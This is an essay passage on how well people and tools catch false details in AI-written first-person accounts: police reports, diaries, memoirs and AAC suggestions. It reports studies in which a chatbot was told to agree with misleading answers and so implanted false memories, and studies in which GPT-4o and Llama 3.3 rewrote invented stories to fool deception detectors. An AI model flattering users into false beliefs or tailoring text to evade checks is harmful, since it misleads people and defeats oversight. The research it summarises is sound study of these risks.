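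Readers can easily recognize the frog as an error. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the report might have included a threat or a confession from the show, which would be much harder to notice.

### Keeping the first draft

Measuring how often such errors occur, and how often officers catch them, would require comparing the model's drafts with the final reports. EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in July 2025 and found that the company didn't keep the drafts. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, there was no record of which sentences the model had written. If a final report contained a false statement, the officer could blame the software, and nobody could check whether the software had written it.

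An Axon product manager told customers that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for them and prosecutors. A colleague compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type themselves. The comparison is weak because the software writes part of the report, so the officer isn't the only author.

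In a written response to questions about Draft One, Axon said its safeguards make the use of AI visible at every stage. The program's logs record who used it and when, but not who wrote a particular sentence. Some departments couldn't list their AI-written reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports weren't searchable, while the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, which puts a disclosure in each report, found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months.

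Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025:

| | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer in the report | A notice on every page |
| Officer's duty | Certify that they checked its accuracy | Sign to verify its accuracy |
| First draft | No retention rule that EFF mentions | Keep it as long as the final report |

EFF describes California's law as the stricter of the two. The governor signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The law also requires a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, only the final report counts as the officer's statement, so a defense lawyer couldn't treat an error in the first draft as the officer's own words. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes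 Seattle, have gone further and decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI.

EFF pointed out that to comply with California's rule, police departments would have to get Axon to change Draft One, have officers save the first drafts themselves, or stop using the program. Axon seems to have changed the program. The May 2026 user guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among its auditing tools, so the criticism that drafts always disappear is probably out of date.

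Keeping the drafts would make a proper accuracy study possible. Suppose the footage shows no threatening gesture. If the draft mentions one and the final report doesn't, the officer caught the error. If both mention one, the officer either missed the error or had supplied the gesture in the notes. If only the final report mentions one, the officer added it, perhaps from memory of something the camera didn't capture.

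### Checking events against the footage

The closest thing to such a study so far is a pilot that Mustafa and Husain published in November 2026. They note that earlier studies of AI tools for body-camera footage measured adoption or time saved without checking whether the output matched the recording. Their test set, UKBWV-27, contains 118 minutes of footage in 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces. Each system lists the events in a recording with their start and end times and transcribes the speech, labeling each speaker as, for example, an officer or a member of the public.

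A language model then judges whether each event is supported. It receives the recording and one event at a time, with the people's roles, the times and a description, but not the reference annotations. An event counts as supported only if it is visible or clearly audible in the recording. Events that are partly right, too unclear to decide, or duplicates count as unsupported.

| System | Unsupported events | Utterances with the wrong speaker | Wrong words in transcript |
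|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% |

The best system got nearly all the words right, but it attributed more than a quarter of the utterances to the wrong speaker or missed them entirely. Naming the wrong speaker is a serious error in a first-person report, since a suspect who says "he hit me" and an officer who says it are making opposite accusations.

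To test the judge, two people labelled 100 events without seeing its verdicts. It agreed with their final labels on 96, with a kappa of 0.90. It passed 72 of the 75 supported events and flagged 24 of the 25 unsupported ones, so its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.96. The correction for a judge's mistakes then gives

true rate = (0.136 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.96 − 1) ≈ 0.10

About 10% of the best system's events would therefore be unsupported. But 75 supported events are too few to estimate the specificity precisely. Its 95% interval is 89% to 99%, and that uncertainty alone allows a true rate of unsupported events from 3% to 13%. The gap between the best system and Gemini 3.1 Pro is far too small to be meaningful.

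An unsupported event isn't necessarily invented. Of the 25 events that the human annotators counted as unsupported, five were partly right and five were too unclear to decide.

The recordings are also unusual. News outlets published 24 of the 27, often because something dramatic had happened, and the systems may have encountered the footage or news stories about it in training. A routine traffic stop could be easier to describe. The best system was worse at detecting events in noisy recordings, with an F1 of 63.1 overall but 49.7 on recordings dominated by shouting or crowds.

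The pilot's systems produced lists of events and transcripts from video, not finished police reports, and no officer reviewed or corrected the output. The pilot didn't test Draft One, which uses only audio, or Code Four. A finished report could have fewer false events than these lists because an officer removed some, or more because a model had to join the events into a story. The 13.6% is therefore not an error rate for police reports, but it shows that a model can still include unsupported events when it has the recording.

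## Checking an account when no records exist

The phone held no evidence either way for four of the nine claims in the diary entry, including those about the sister and the crying. Most memoirs come with even less evidence. An evaluator can still examine the wording of such an account, have the model write it again, or look for contradictions.

### Traces of memory in the wording

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a theory, called reality monitoring, of how people distinguish their own memories from things they only imagined. The theory predicts that memories of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail, such as sounds, places and times, because the person perceived them, while imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Researchers who study lying later applied the idea to other people's statements. "I cried the whole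 way home" would score low, while "I cried by the rail on the upper deck, and the engine was so loud that nobody heard" would score high.

The amount of detail in a person's account is a modest clue to whether it is true. Truth tellers typically report more details than liars, with a difference of d = 0.55, according to Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. At 0.55, a random true statement would have more details than a random lie about 65% of the time. A single diary entry is harder to judge because nobody knows how many details a true version would have had.

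The verifiability approach counts only the details that somebody could check. Liars want to seem forthcoming without getting caught, so they should tend to avoid such details. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, list four kinds of checkable detail: things done with an identifiable person, things such a person witnessed, things a security camera may have caught, and things that left a record, such as a card payment. The evaluator uses the number of these details as evidence and doesn't have to check any of them.

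The ferry trip counts as a checkable detail because Marta could confirm it. The invented details count too, since Marta knows whether she is the narrator's sister and a death leaves official records. A human liar might avoid claims that are so easy to disprove, but a language model doesn't leave them out for fear of being caught, so the reasoning behind counting checkable details doesn't apply to it. The count is still useful as a list of people to ask and documents to look for.

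### Recalled and imagined stories

*Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (Sap, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of real and imagined personal stories. Crowdworkers wrote diary-like stories about a memorable event from their recent lives, plus a short summary. Other workers received only a summary and wrote an imagined first-person story about the event. Some of the original writers retold their own story several months later. The resulting dataset contains 6,854 stories on 2,788 topics.

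The writers who imagined an experience had a true outline of what had happened to someone else and had to invent the rest, much like a model with three records from a phone.

Sap and colleagues measured how predictably each story flowed, using probabilities from the language model GPT-3:

sequentiality = [log P(sentence, given the topic and the earlier sentences) − log P(sentence, given the topic alone)] / sentence length

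A high value means the earlier sentences make the next one much easier to predict. After "We boarded the ferry", a sentence about finding seats scores high and one about a stranger's parrot scores low. The story's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

Imagined stories had higher sequentiality than recalled ones. They were also shorter, with fewer concrete words and fewer references to events that took place in the story, as opposed to events a character feared or hoped for. In 240 stories that people annotated sentence by sentence, the imagined ones had fewer minor events but not fewer major ones.

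Recalled stories had more words about time and space, as reality monitoring predicts, but also more words about thinking, which it does not predict. The difference in sequentiality may arise because people who lived through an event write stories that match their own summary better than a stranger's story would. Imagined sentences followed from earlier sentences as well as recalled ones did, but were less closely linked to the summary, which served as the topic.

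When people retold their stories after a few months, the stories were shorter and more sequential, closer to the imagined ones, so a memoir of events from thirty years ago might look imagined even if it's accurate. *Recollection versus Imagination* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same collection, also found that stories about frequently recalled memories flowed more smoothly, but the 2022 study found no such link with its larger model.

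With thousands of stories, even small differences are statistically significant. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how useful the clues are on 505 stories from the collection. People who rated the stories for detail gave the true ones 6.73 out of 10 on average and the imagined ones 6.23 (d = 0.30). At that difference, a random true story would get a higher rating than a random imagined one only about 58% of the time. People who rated truthfulness directly did no better than chance. A language model they had trained on the rest of the collection classified 78% of the stories correctly.

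### When a model supplies the detail

Detail has never been a reliable sign that a skilled writer's account is genuine, and AI now gives everyone access to skilled writing. The survey *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) cites evidence that expert-written fake reviews are highly informative and descriptive, though researchers often assume that fake reviews lack detail.

Kleinberg and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the imagined stories for readers who would judge them by their detail. The readers' small advantage disappeared (d = −0.04). The rewritten stories were about a third shorter than the true ones, yet readers rated them just as detailed. Other readers rated the new versions as realistic a continuation of the original summaries as the old ones, so the added material didn't stand out as implausible.

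The rewriting worked only against the test it was aimed at. When GPT-4o tailored the stories to a simple word-counting classifier instead, the classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, but human readers could still use detail as a clue (d = 0.36). This gives little reassurance about memoirs, because a prompt like GuideLLM's, which asks for vivid chapters, already tailors the text to readers who like detail, even though nobody intends to deceive them.

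Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had people and the model Llama 3.3 rewrite true stories to look invented and invented stories to look true. People lowered a story's reality-monitoring score when they wanted it to look invented and raised the score when they wanted it to look true. The model raised the score in both cases. A trained classifier labeled about nine in ten of the invented stories the model rewrote as true, compared with about half of those that people rewrote.

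The classifier accepted about a third of the invented stories after Llama 3.3 paraphrased them once, with no attempt to deceive. Pfründer and colleagues had picked stories that the classifier had originally labelled correctly with high confidence, so some of that change might have happened with any rewording. But people often ask a chatbot to tidy up a diary entry, and this could be enough to obscure the clues.

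One example is an invented story about breakfast with a niece. In the original, the narrator collects her at about 9 a.m. Llama's version omits the time and adds that the day was perfect for creating "lasting memories". The new wording moved the classifier towards "true", even though it left out one of the few details that anyone could have checked.

Both experiments started with stories that people had written, so we can't infer from them how a model's own diary entries would score. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are also old models, though newer ones are unlikely to be worse at adding detail. I expect sequentiality to fail in the opposite direction. A model chooses words that are likely to follow the earlier ones, so even an accurate entry written from good records could look imagined.

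Asking a language model whether an account sounds true is not a reliable check. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that models judged 67% to 99% of messages to be true, while people judged 59% to 64% to be true and were right only about half the time. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve later studies in which the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash was right at most 57.7% of the time.

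### Asking the model again

A model should give the same detail every time if it has evidence for it, but the detail may change if the model is guessing. In 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales used this idea in SelfCheckGPT, a method that needs no outside records. It has the model answer the same request several times with some randomness, then checks how well the extra answers support each sentence of the first one. They tested it on biographies written by GPT-3.

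Suppose we give the model the phone's three records again and get five more diary entries. A simple version of the score is the share of new entries that lack the detail, so a higher score makes the detail more suspicious.

| Detail in the original entry | New entries with it | Score | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta is moving to Porto | 5 of 5 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Marta is the narrator's sister | 4 of 5 | 0.2 | No |
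| They had lunch | 3 of 5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The narrator cried | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | No |

The method correctly singles out the crying, but it rates the invented sister as more reliable than the real lunch because two of the entries happened to leave the lunch out.

Semantic entropy, which also dates from 2023, can avoid the problem with the lunch. It sorts a model's answers to a question into groups with the same meaning, then measures how spread out they are. To check longer texts, it has a model turn each claim into questions, such as "Who is Marta to the narrator?", and asks each one several times. In a simple version,

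semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over the groups. If four answers are "sister" and one is "friend", the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.50. If the five answers about the journey home are that the narrator cried, slept, felt relieved, felt angry and read a book, each p is 0.2 and the entropy is 1.61, the highest possible with five answers. If all five entries agree, it is zero.

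The claim about the lunch should now hold up, because the model can read the calendar entry when asked about it. The claim about the sister still looks fairly safe.

An invented sister can pass a repeated-sampling check because the check measures what the model tends to write. Many stories in its training text probably feature a sister who moves away, so the model readily writes "sister" whenever a woman's name appears next to a farewell. A detail that the model tends to produce will recur across samples and pass. The false children in Renze's memoir, which turned up in several entries, could have passed in the same way.

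The paper on semantic entropy is open about this limit and claims to detect only errors that change between runs.

Semantic entropy probes, from 2024, save compute by predicting the entropy from the model's internal activations in a single run. Other later methods make finer distinctions by measuring how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups. These changes don't help with the sister, because an invented answer that the model gives confidently every time still looks like knowledge. Rewording the question could help more, as could asking a second model with different habits. But models from different families often make the same mistakes, as Yang and colleagues found with juries of judges.

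We could also let the model answer "the records don't say". That might well catch the invented sister, but we'd be asking the model to audit its own claims rather than testing whether it gives the same answer each time. Self-auditing has the weaknesses that MirageBench found.

The evaluator also needs the original model and everything it received, which may not be available for a finished memoir. The method doesn't work on details that the person added afterwards. If the phone's owner added that they ate sardines, no new sample will mention sardines, so this true detail will look more like an invention than anything else in the entry.

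I think repeated sampling is most useful for deciding what to ask the person about first. If a detail appears in one entry out of five, it is very likely a guess, and the person can settle it quickly. Even a detail that appears in all five still needs other support.

### Contradictions within and between texts

Finding a contradiction can prove that something in an account is false, which neither of the other methods can do. The evaluator collects every date, age, birth, death, move and family tie from everything the narrator has written and puts them on one timeline. For example, a narrator who turned 30 in 2015 was 13 or 14 in 1999, so if a memoir puts their first day at primary school in 1999, at least one of these dates is wrong.

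Some contradictions appear only when several texts are put together. Imagine three entries from the same year:

- 20 April: "We buried Dad in March."
- 1 June: "Marta rang and we talked for an hour."
- 14 June: "We had not spoken since Dad's funeral."

Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't, so a checker that compares two sentences at a time would miss the problem. If we had only the June entries, for example, the funeral could have taken place between them.

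We can't tell from the contradiction alone which entry is wrong, if either is. The narrator may have misdated the funeral, the phone call may never have happened, the silence may be invented, or the entries may refer to two different people named Marta. People also contradict themselves all the time, so we can't conclude that a model is to blame.

Finding no contradictions proves much less than finding one. Claims are consistent if some possible course of events would make them all true, and usually many would. The diary entry would be just as consistent if it said "my cousin Marta" instead of "my sister Marta."

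More text from the same narrator doesn't help much in checking an account if the texts share a source. Twenty entries that call Marta the narrator's sister may all repeat one guess that a model copied or a memory system stored. If a twenty-first entry came from the owner and called her a friend, a checker that went with the majority would flag the only correct entry.

A coherent story isn't suspicious either. Sui and colleagues argue that chatbots' false responses are more coherent than true ones, partly because story-like responses tend to be coherent. They found a link between story-likeness and coherence, but its pseudo R² was only 0.004, meaning that one measure explained almost none of the variation in the other.

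### False experience and machine authorship

These methods assess whether an account is true, not whether a machine wrote it. The two questions are easy to confuse because, in much of the research, every machine-written account is also false.

Hotel reviews are the main example. In *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023) compared 1,200 reviews, some written by ChatGPT and the rest by people. ChatGPT's were more emotional, more descriptive, more analytic in style and harder to read. Software could tell AI-written from human-written text 66% to 86% of the time, across these reviews and a set of news headlines. Markowitz and colleagues call AI text about personal experiences "inherently deceptive" because a chatbot has never stayed in a hotel.

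The finding that ChatGPT was more descriptive is another blow to the idea that false accounts lack detail. (A later paper that Markowitz co-wrote describes the result the other way round, as "less descriptive" than deceptive human reviews. The original abstract has "more descriptive" than human text.)

*I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) makes it possible to separate signs that a review is false from signs that AI wrote it. It compared 400 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels with 400 by people who had never stayed at them and 400 by ChatGPT. Software estimated 13 traits of each review's apparent author, such as age, empathy and openness, and a classifier used these estimates to tell the groups apart.

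| Comparison | True or false | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and genuine guests | False and true | 0.966 |
| ChatGPT and people who made it up | Both false | 0.925 |
| Genuine guests and people who made it up | True and false | 0.678 |

The classifier was mostly detecting ChatGPT, whose reviews varied less in personality than people's did, rather than false experience. The second comparison was nearly as easy as the first, even though nobody in either group had stayed at the hotel. Telling true reviews from false ones was much harder when people had written both.

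*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) treats detecting machine-written reviews as a different task from detecting fake reviews written by humans, because the deception in a machine-written review is about who wrote it.

AI-text detectors are built to tell whether AI wrote a text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) judges them by how often they mistake AI text for human text and how often they mistake human text for AI text. Even a detector that never made either error couldn't tell us whether Marta is the owner's sister. If the model had written only "Marta and I took the ferry on Saturday and had lunch. She is moving to Porto", the detector should flag the entry even though it is true. It should also pass a false entry if the owner invented the sister without AI help.

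The idea that AI text is inherently deceptive doesn't carry over well to diaries, because the phone's owner really did take the ferry, whereas a chatbot's hotel review has no guest behind it. The hotel studies can't show how to tell which of a diary's claims are true, because they contain no true reviews written by a model. The larger collection in *MAiDE-up* (2024) has the same gap, with 10,000 real reviews by people and 10,000 fake ones by AI in ten languages. Researchers could fill it by having a model write up real guests' notes, then testing whether any of the clues separate those reviews from the ones it made up.

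## Whether people notice false details in text written for them

The last person to check a first-person account is usually the person it describes. They know their own life best, but to correct a false detail they also have to read the draft closely, remember the day well enough to spot the mistake, and care enough to fix it. An officer who signs a Draft One report has to do the same.

### Putting a name to an AI draft

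Three studies looked at what people do with AI text or how it affects their writing, but none measured whether people caught factual errors.

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to each produce four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a draft by OpenAI's GPT-3, chose one of three drafts, and accepted one draft as it was. They uploaded each postcard to a website and filled in the author's name. People felt less ownership of the text when they had less influence over it, but they often didn't credit the AI. A second study with 96 people found the same pattern. Training GPT-3 on a participant's own writing didn't change this pattern.

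LMU's *Who wrote it?* (2023), a summary from the lead researcher's university, mentions "a number of cases" in which people named themselves as the author of a postcard they had not written and did not feel they owned. A name on a text is therefore weak evidence that the person endorses every sentence. The study provides no evidence about accuracy, because the participants only pretended to be in New York and their postcards had no facts to check.

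In the wedding-vow study, Baumler and colleagues had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts to match their own style. Measured with software that compares writing styles, the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to what the same people had written alone. Participants wrote about different things in the two conditions, which may exaggerate the gap. But they rated the edited drafts to be as true to their style as their unassisted writing, and 58 said they would prefer to work this way in future.

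People who don't notice a model's style may still notice details it invented. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, and one participant changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". So people check facts to some extent. We don't know how many errors they left in, and checking was easy for them because they had made up the details themselves shortly before.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied opinions rather than facts. They had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users of the model. People chose how much to rely on it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The heavy users did notice a change, since they more often reported that their essay was less creative and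 not in their own voice.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021. The models changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped "perhaps". A similar edit to a diary could turn "perhaps I cried" into "I cried". The students never saw these edits, so we can't tell whether they would have objected.

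### Changes to people's own statements

The most direct evidence comes from research on witness statements. The problem is a real one for the courts. Official investigations into the Hillsborough football disaster found that police had deliberately altered 164 testimonies, according to Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?*

In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017), people watched a short film of a man attacking a woman at a bus stop and typed a statement about it. The researchers then secretly changed up to four details. For example, they gave the victim an average build, or had the man push her to the ground instead of into the bus stop. The witnesses later read a printout of the altered statement and answered questions about ten details, including the changed ones.

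| Delay | Witnesses | Changed details | Noticed during the interview | Noticed then or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 29 | 82 | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 40 | 108 | 75% | 88% |
| One month | 32 | 78 | 37% | 54% |

The last column adds changes that people identified only in a later questionnaire, which told them that the researchers had altered some participants' statements.

The original statements were right about at least 97% of these details, so the witnesses had taken in what was later changed. In the film, the bystanders rode away on their bicycles, but when the statement said they walked, witnesses noticed the change only 10% of the time after a month.

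Across all three experiments, the witnesses objected to only 23 details that nobody had changed. If someone objects to a detail in a draft, they are probably right, but we learn much less if they don't object.

Suppose a draft contains four small false details, and its reader has the same independent chance of noticing each one. If that chance is 75%, the reader catches all four about 32% of the time. If it is 37%, the reader catches all four about 2% of the time. People usually write diary entries within a day or two of the events, but a memoir may describe events from decades ago.

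False details could be easier to notice in a real draft than in these statements, because many people who use a chatbot know that it makes things up, while the witnesses had no reason to expect changes. But they could also be harder to notice, because the interviewer drew attention to each changed detail and a diary app wouldn't.

Language models also add details, while Sagana and colleagues only changed existing ones. They describe an earlier experiment by van Bergen and colleagues that included additions, where people caught 55% of the false details after a day and 27.5% after two weeks. In another experiment, by Christianson and colleagues, people told to look for errors caught 71.6% when they read the statement aloud themselves, but only 15% when the experimenter read it to them. So having a phone read out a diary entry is probably a poor way to check it.

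### False details about one's own life

People also miss false details about their own past, though there is less evidence for this than for films about strangers. *Deceiving suspects about the content of their alibis* cites a study in which up to 40% of people failed to notice changes to their accounts of their own wrongdoing.

In the experiment closest to reading an invented diary entry, Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg (1997) had ten people record everyday events for a week, then gave them a surprise test four months later. The test mixed their own entries with false ones, and people fairly often accepted the false entries as their own. Sagana and colleagues suggest that people may need little evidence to recognize such ordinary events as their own.

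*Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories* (Conway, Collins and colleagues, 1996) found that two diarists recognized most of their true entries after seven months. This alone does not show that they could detect false entries, because someone who accepted every entry would also recognize all the true ones.

How easily a person catches an invented detail must also depend on what it is. Anyone would notice if the text mentioned a sister they don't have. "I cried the whole way home" is harder to catch, because someone who was sad that day could easily believe it.

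Accepting a false detail can also change a person's memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people accepted altered versions of what they had reported about an event and explained them as their own. Explaining the false versions shifted their later reports of the event to match.

### Noticing a change and saying nothing

These experiments resemble research on "choice blindness", in which people seem not to notice that they have received something they didn't choose. In the first experiment, in 2005, people picked which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the other face and asked why they had chosen it. People objected in only 13% of these trials, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

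Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people notice when something has been switched but don't mention it. They switched pictures on a computer screen and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after a switch whether or not the person reported it.

This is good evidence that people registered the switches at some level, but their pupils might react before they are aware of anything odd. The evidence for unreported switches is also limited, because only 11 people in the first of the two experiments had usable data for them.

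If Grassi and colleagues are right, low detection rates partly reflect reluctance to speak up. Someone alone with an AI draft has no experimenter to contradict, so they might correct more errors. They might also notice a false detail but leave it in because it sounds good or isn't worth the trouble of fixing, and the text would then be the same as if they had missed it.

### Chatbots that change memories

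A chatbot can also create a false memory before anyone writes an account. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

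One group answered on an online form, another through a scripted chatbot, and a third through a chatbot that ran on a language model and was instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone confirmed that there was a camera, this third chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. A control group skipped the questions. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

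| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the 36.4% as a share of people, but it is an average of 1.82 false details out of 5.

Misleading questions caused many of the false memories even without AI, since people who answered them on an online form had twice the control group's rate. The language model's replies seem to have added about 10 percentage points, the initial difference between the two chatbots. The gap between the language-model group and the control group shrank from 26 to 16 points within a week because the control group's memories got worse.

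A follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), tested reading as well as conversation. 180 people read a news article, and all but a control group then either read a summary of it by GPT-4o or discussed it with the model. For half of those who read a summary or had a discussion, the model mixed in false information. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories.

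The evidence on reading alone is weaker. The study's abstract says that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The car-accident experiment in Kohno's paper did find an effect from reading alone.

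MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people saw images, then AI-generated videos based on edited versions of those images. These participants had about twice as many false recollections as a control group. A diary app that illustrates its entries could have a similar effect.

None of these experiments tested what happens when people read an invented memory of their own lives. The participants had watched or read about strangers, and the researchers had set up the AI to mislead the participants. The phone's owner knows far more about their own family than a witness knows about a robber's car. But the diary entry is written in the owner's voice, and they may reread it for years.

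Older research shows that people can come to remember events that never happened to them. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 35% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall. They also cite an analysis of eight similar studies with 423 people, in which 30.4% of cases involved false memories and, in another 23%, people accepted the event to some degree.

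The rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included facts about the person and a request to imagine the event, but no photo of it. An AI-written memoir can come close to these conditions, because it puts real facts about a person into a vivid scene. But the researchers in these studies were trying to implant a memory, so their rates probably overstate how often this happens when someone just reads a chapter.

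### People who speak through a device

For some people, accepting a wrong suggestion takes less effort than correcting it. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices let people with speech impairments communicate, often by typing. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) note in *It's Complicated* that speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while typing on some AAC devices can be as slow as 2.

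Suppose someone who types at that speed wants to say "My friend Marta is moving to Porto", and the device suggests "My sister Marta is moving to Porto". Accepting the suggestion might take a single selection, while typing the correct sentence takes three and a half minutes as the other person waits. Replacing just the wrong word takes half a minute, plus the effort of moving to it and deleting it.

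Frisch and colleagues expect that users may accept longer suggestions as they tire. They propose recording when people accept a "close-enough" suggestion and when they feel they have to edit it. Users could also review their logs later and rate how accurate the AI's wording was. Their position paper has no data on how often people leave errors uncorrected.

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes the experience of one person, its lead author Tobias Weinberg, who types on his phone and shows people the screen. He trained GPT-4.1-mini on seven months of his own messages, then used its suggestions for three months. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, and in 114 of those he kept every word the model offered.

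Weinberg was once describing a study when the model added that the researcher "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say this, but he kept it because it was accurate and helpful. A person in a hurry could likewise accept a false addition because it fits.

The paper's main finding on privacy is about true details, not invented ones. When Weinberg talked about his family history, the model filled in accurate details that he had mentioned once or twice. It also brought up his religion when he was introducing himself to an academic. People read his screen as he typed, so they sometimes took a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it. Checking a suggestion before accepting it doesn't help if someone else has already read it. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

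Weinberg probably felt less pressure to accept errors than many AAC users do, because he uses a full on-screen keyboard and averaged about 31 words a minute without suggestions. The study didn't measure how much effort it took to read and reject suggestions.

### Questions, blanks, links and signatures

A better interface could make the owner's check easier or give the owner less to check. The table shows how four remedies might work on the diary entry.

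| Remedy | In the diary example | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A question before writing | "Who is Marta to you?" | Anything the model doesn't ask about |
| A visible blank | "[how you felt on the way home]" | Gaps that the model fills without recognizing them |
| A source link for each claim | The ferry trip links to the photo, and "sister" has no link | A false claim that links to an unreliable source |
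| A sign-off | "I have checked this entry" | Anything the owner misses or lets stand |

None of the studies discussed here measures how many false details people catch with and without a remedy, so the evidence for each one is indirect.

Asking the owner a question lets them answer from memory, before a draft can influence them. StorySage, which interviews people before it writes about them, did well in a simulation, but that test didn't isolate the effect of the questions. The wording matters too. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, misleading questions in an online form were enough to double false memories, so "Who is Marta to you?" is much safer than "When did you last see your sister?"

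Draft One uses blanks, which are hard to overlook, but there is no published count of how often its model leaves one where it should. Source links would let the owner compare a claim with the photo or message behind it, and a missing link would be a warning. But people may not open the links, and the link for "sister" might lead to an old chatbot message.

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested a simpler way to mark AI text. Their editor shows suggestions of at most one sentence in grey, which the writer accepts or ignores. The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with it. They rated their sense of ownership 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the AI-assisted texts, though some of the difference may be due to the different kinds of text.

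Suggestions in the writer's own style restored about 0.43 points of ownership and raised the share of AI text that people used by about 5 percentage points. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon didn't measure accuracy, but a false detail could also be easier to accept in familiar wording. Their editor turns grey suggestions black once the writer accepts them, so anyone rereading the finished letter can't see which sentences came from the model.

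A signature shows who is responsible for a text, but a general sign-off is weak evidence of a careful check, because the ghostwriter study suggests that people readily put their names to text they had little part in. Asking the owner to confirm the riskiest claims one at a time, with questions such as "Is Marta your sister?", would probably work better. In Sagana and colleagues' experiments, the interviewer asked about each changed detail, and after a month people still missed most of the changes. However, the interviewer treated the false details as true instead of asking whether they were.

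The best remedy may also depend on how fast a person types. Someone who types two words a minute can answer "friend" to a question about Marta in half a minute, and then doesn't have to find and correct "sister" later.
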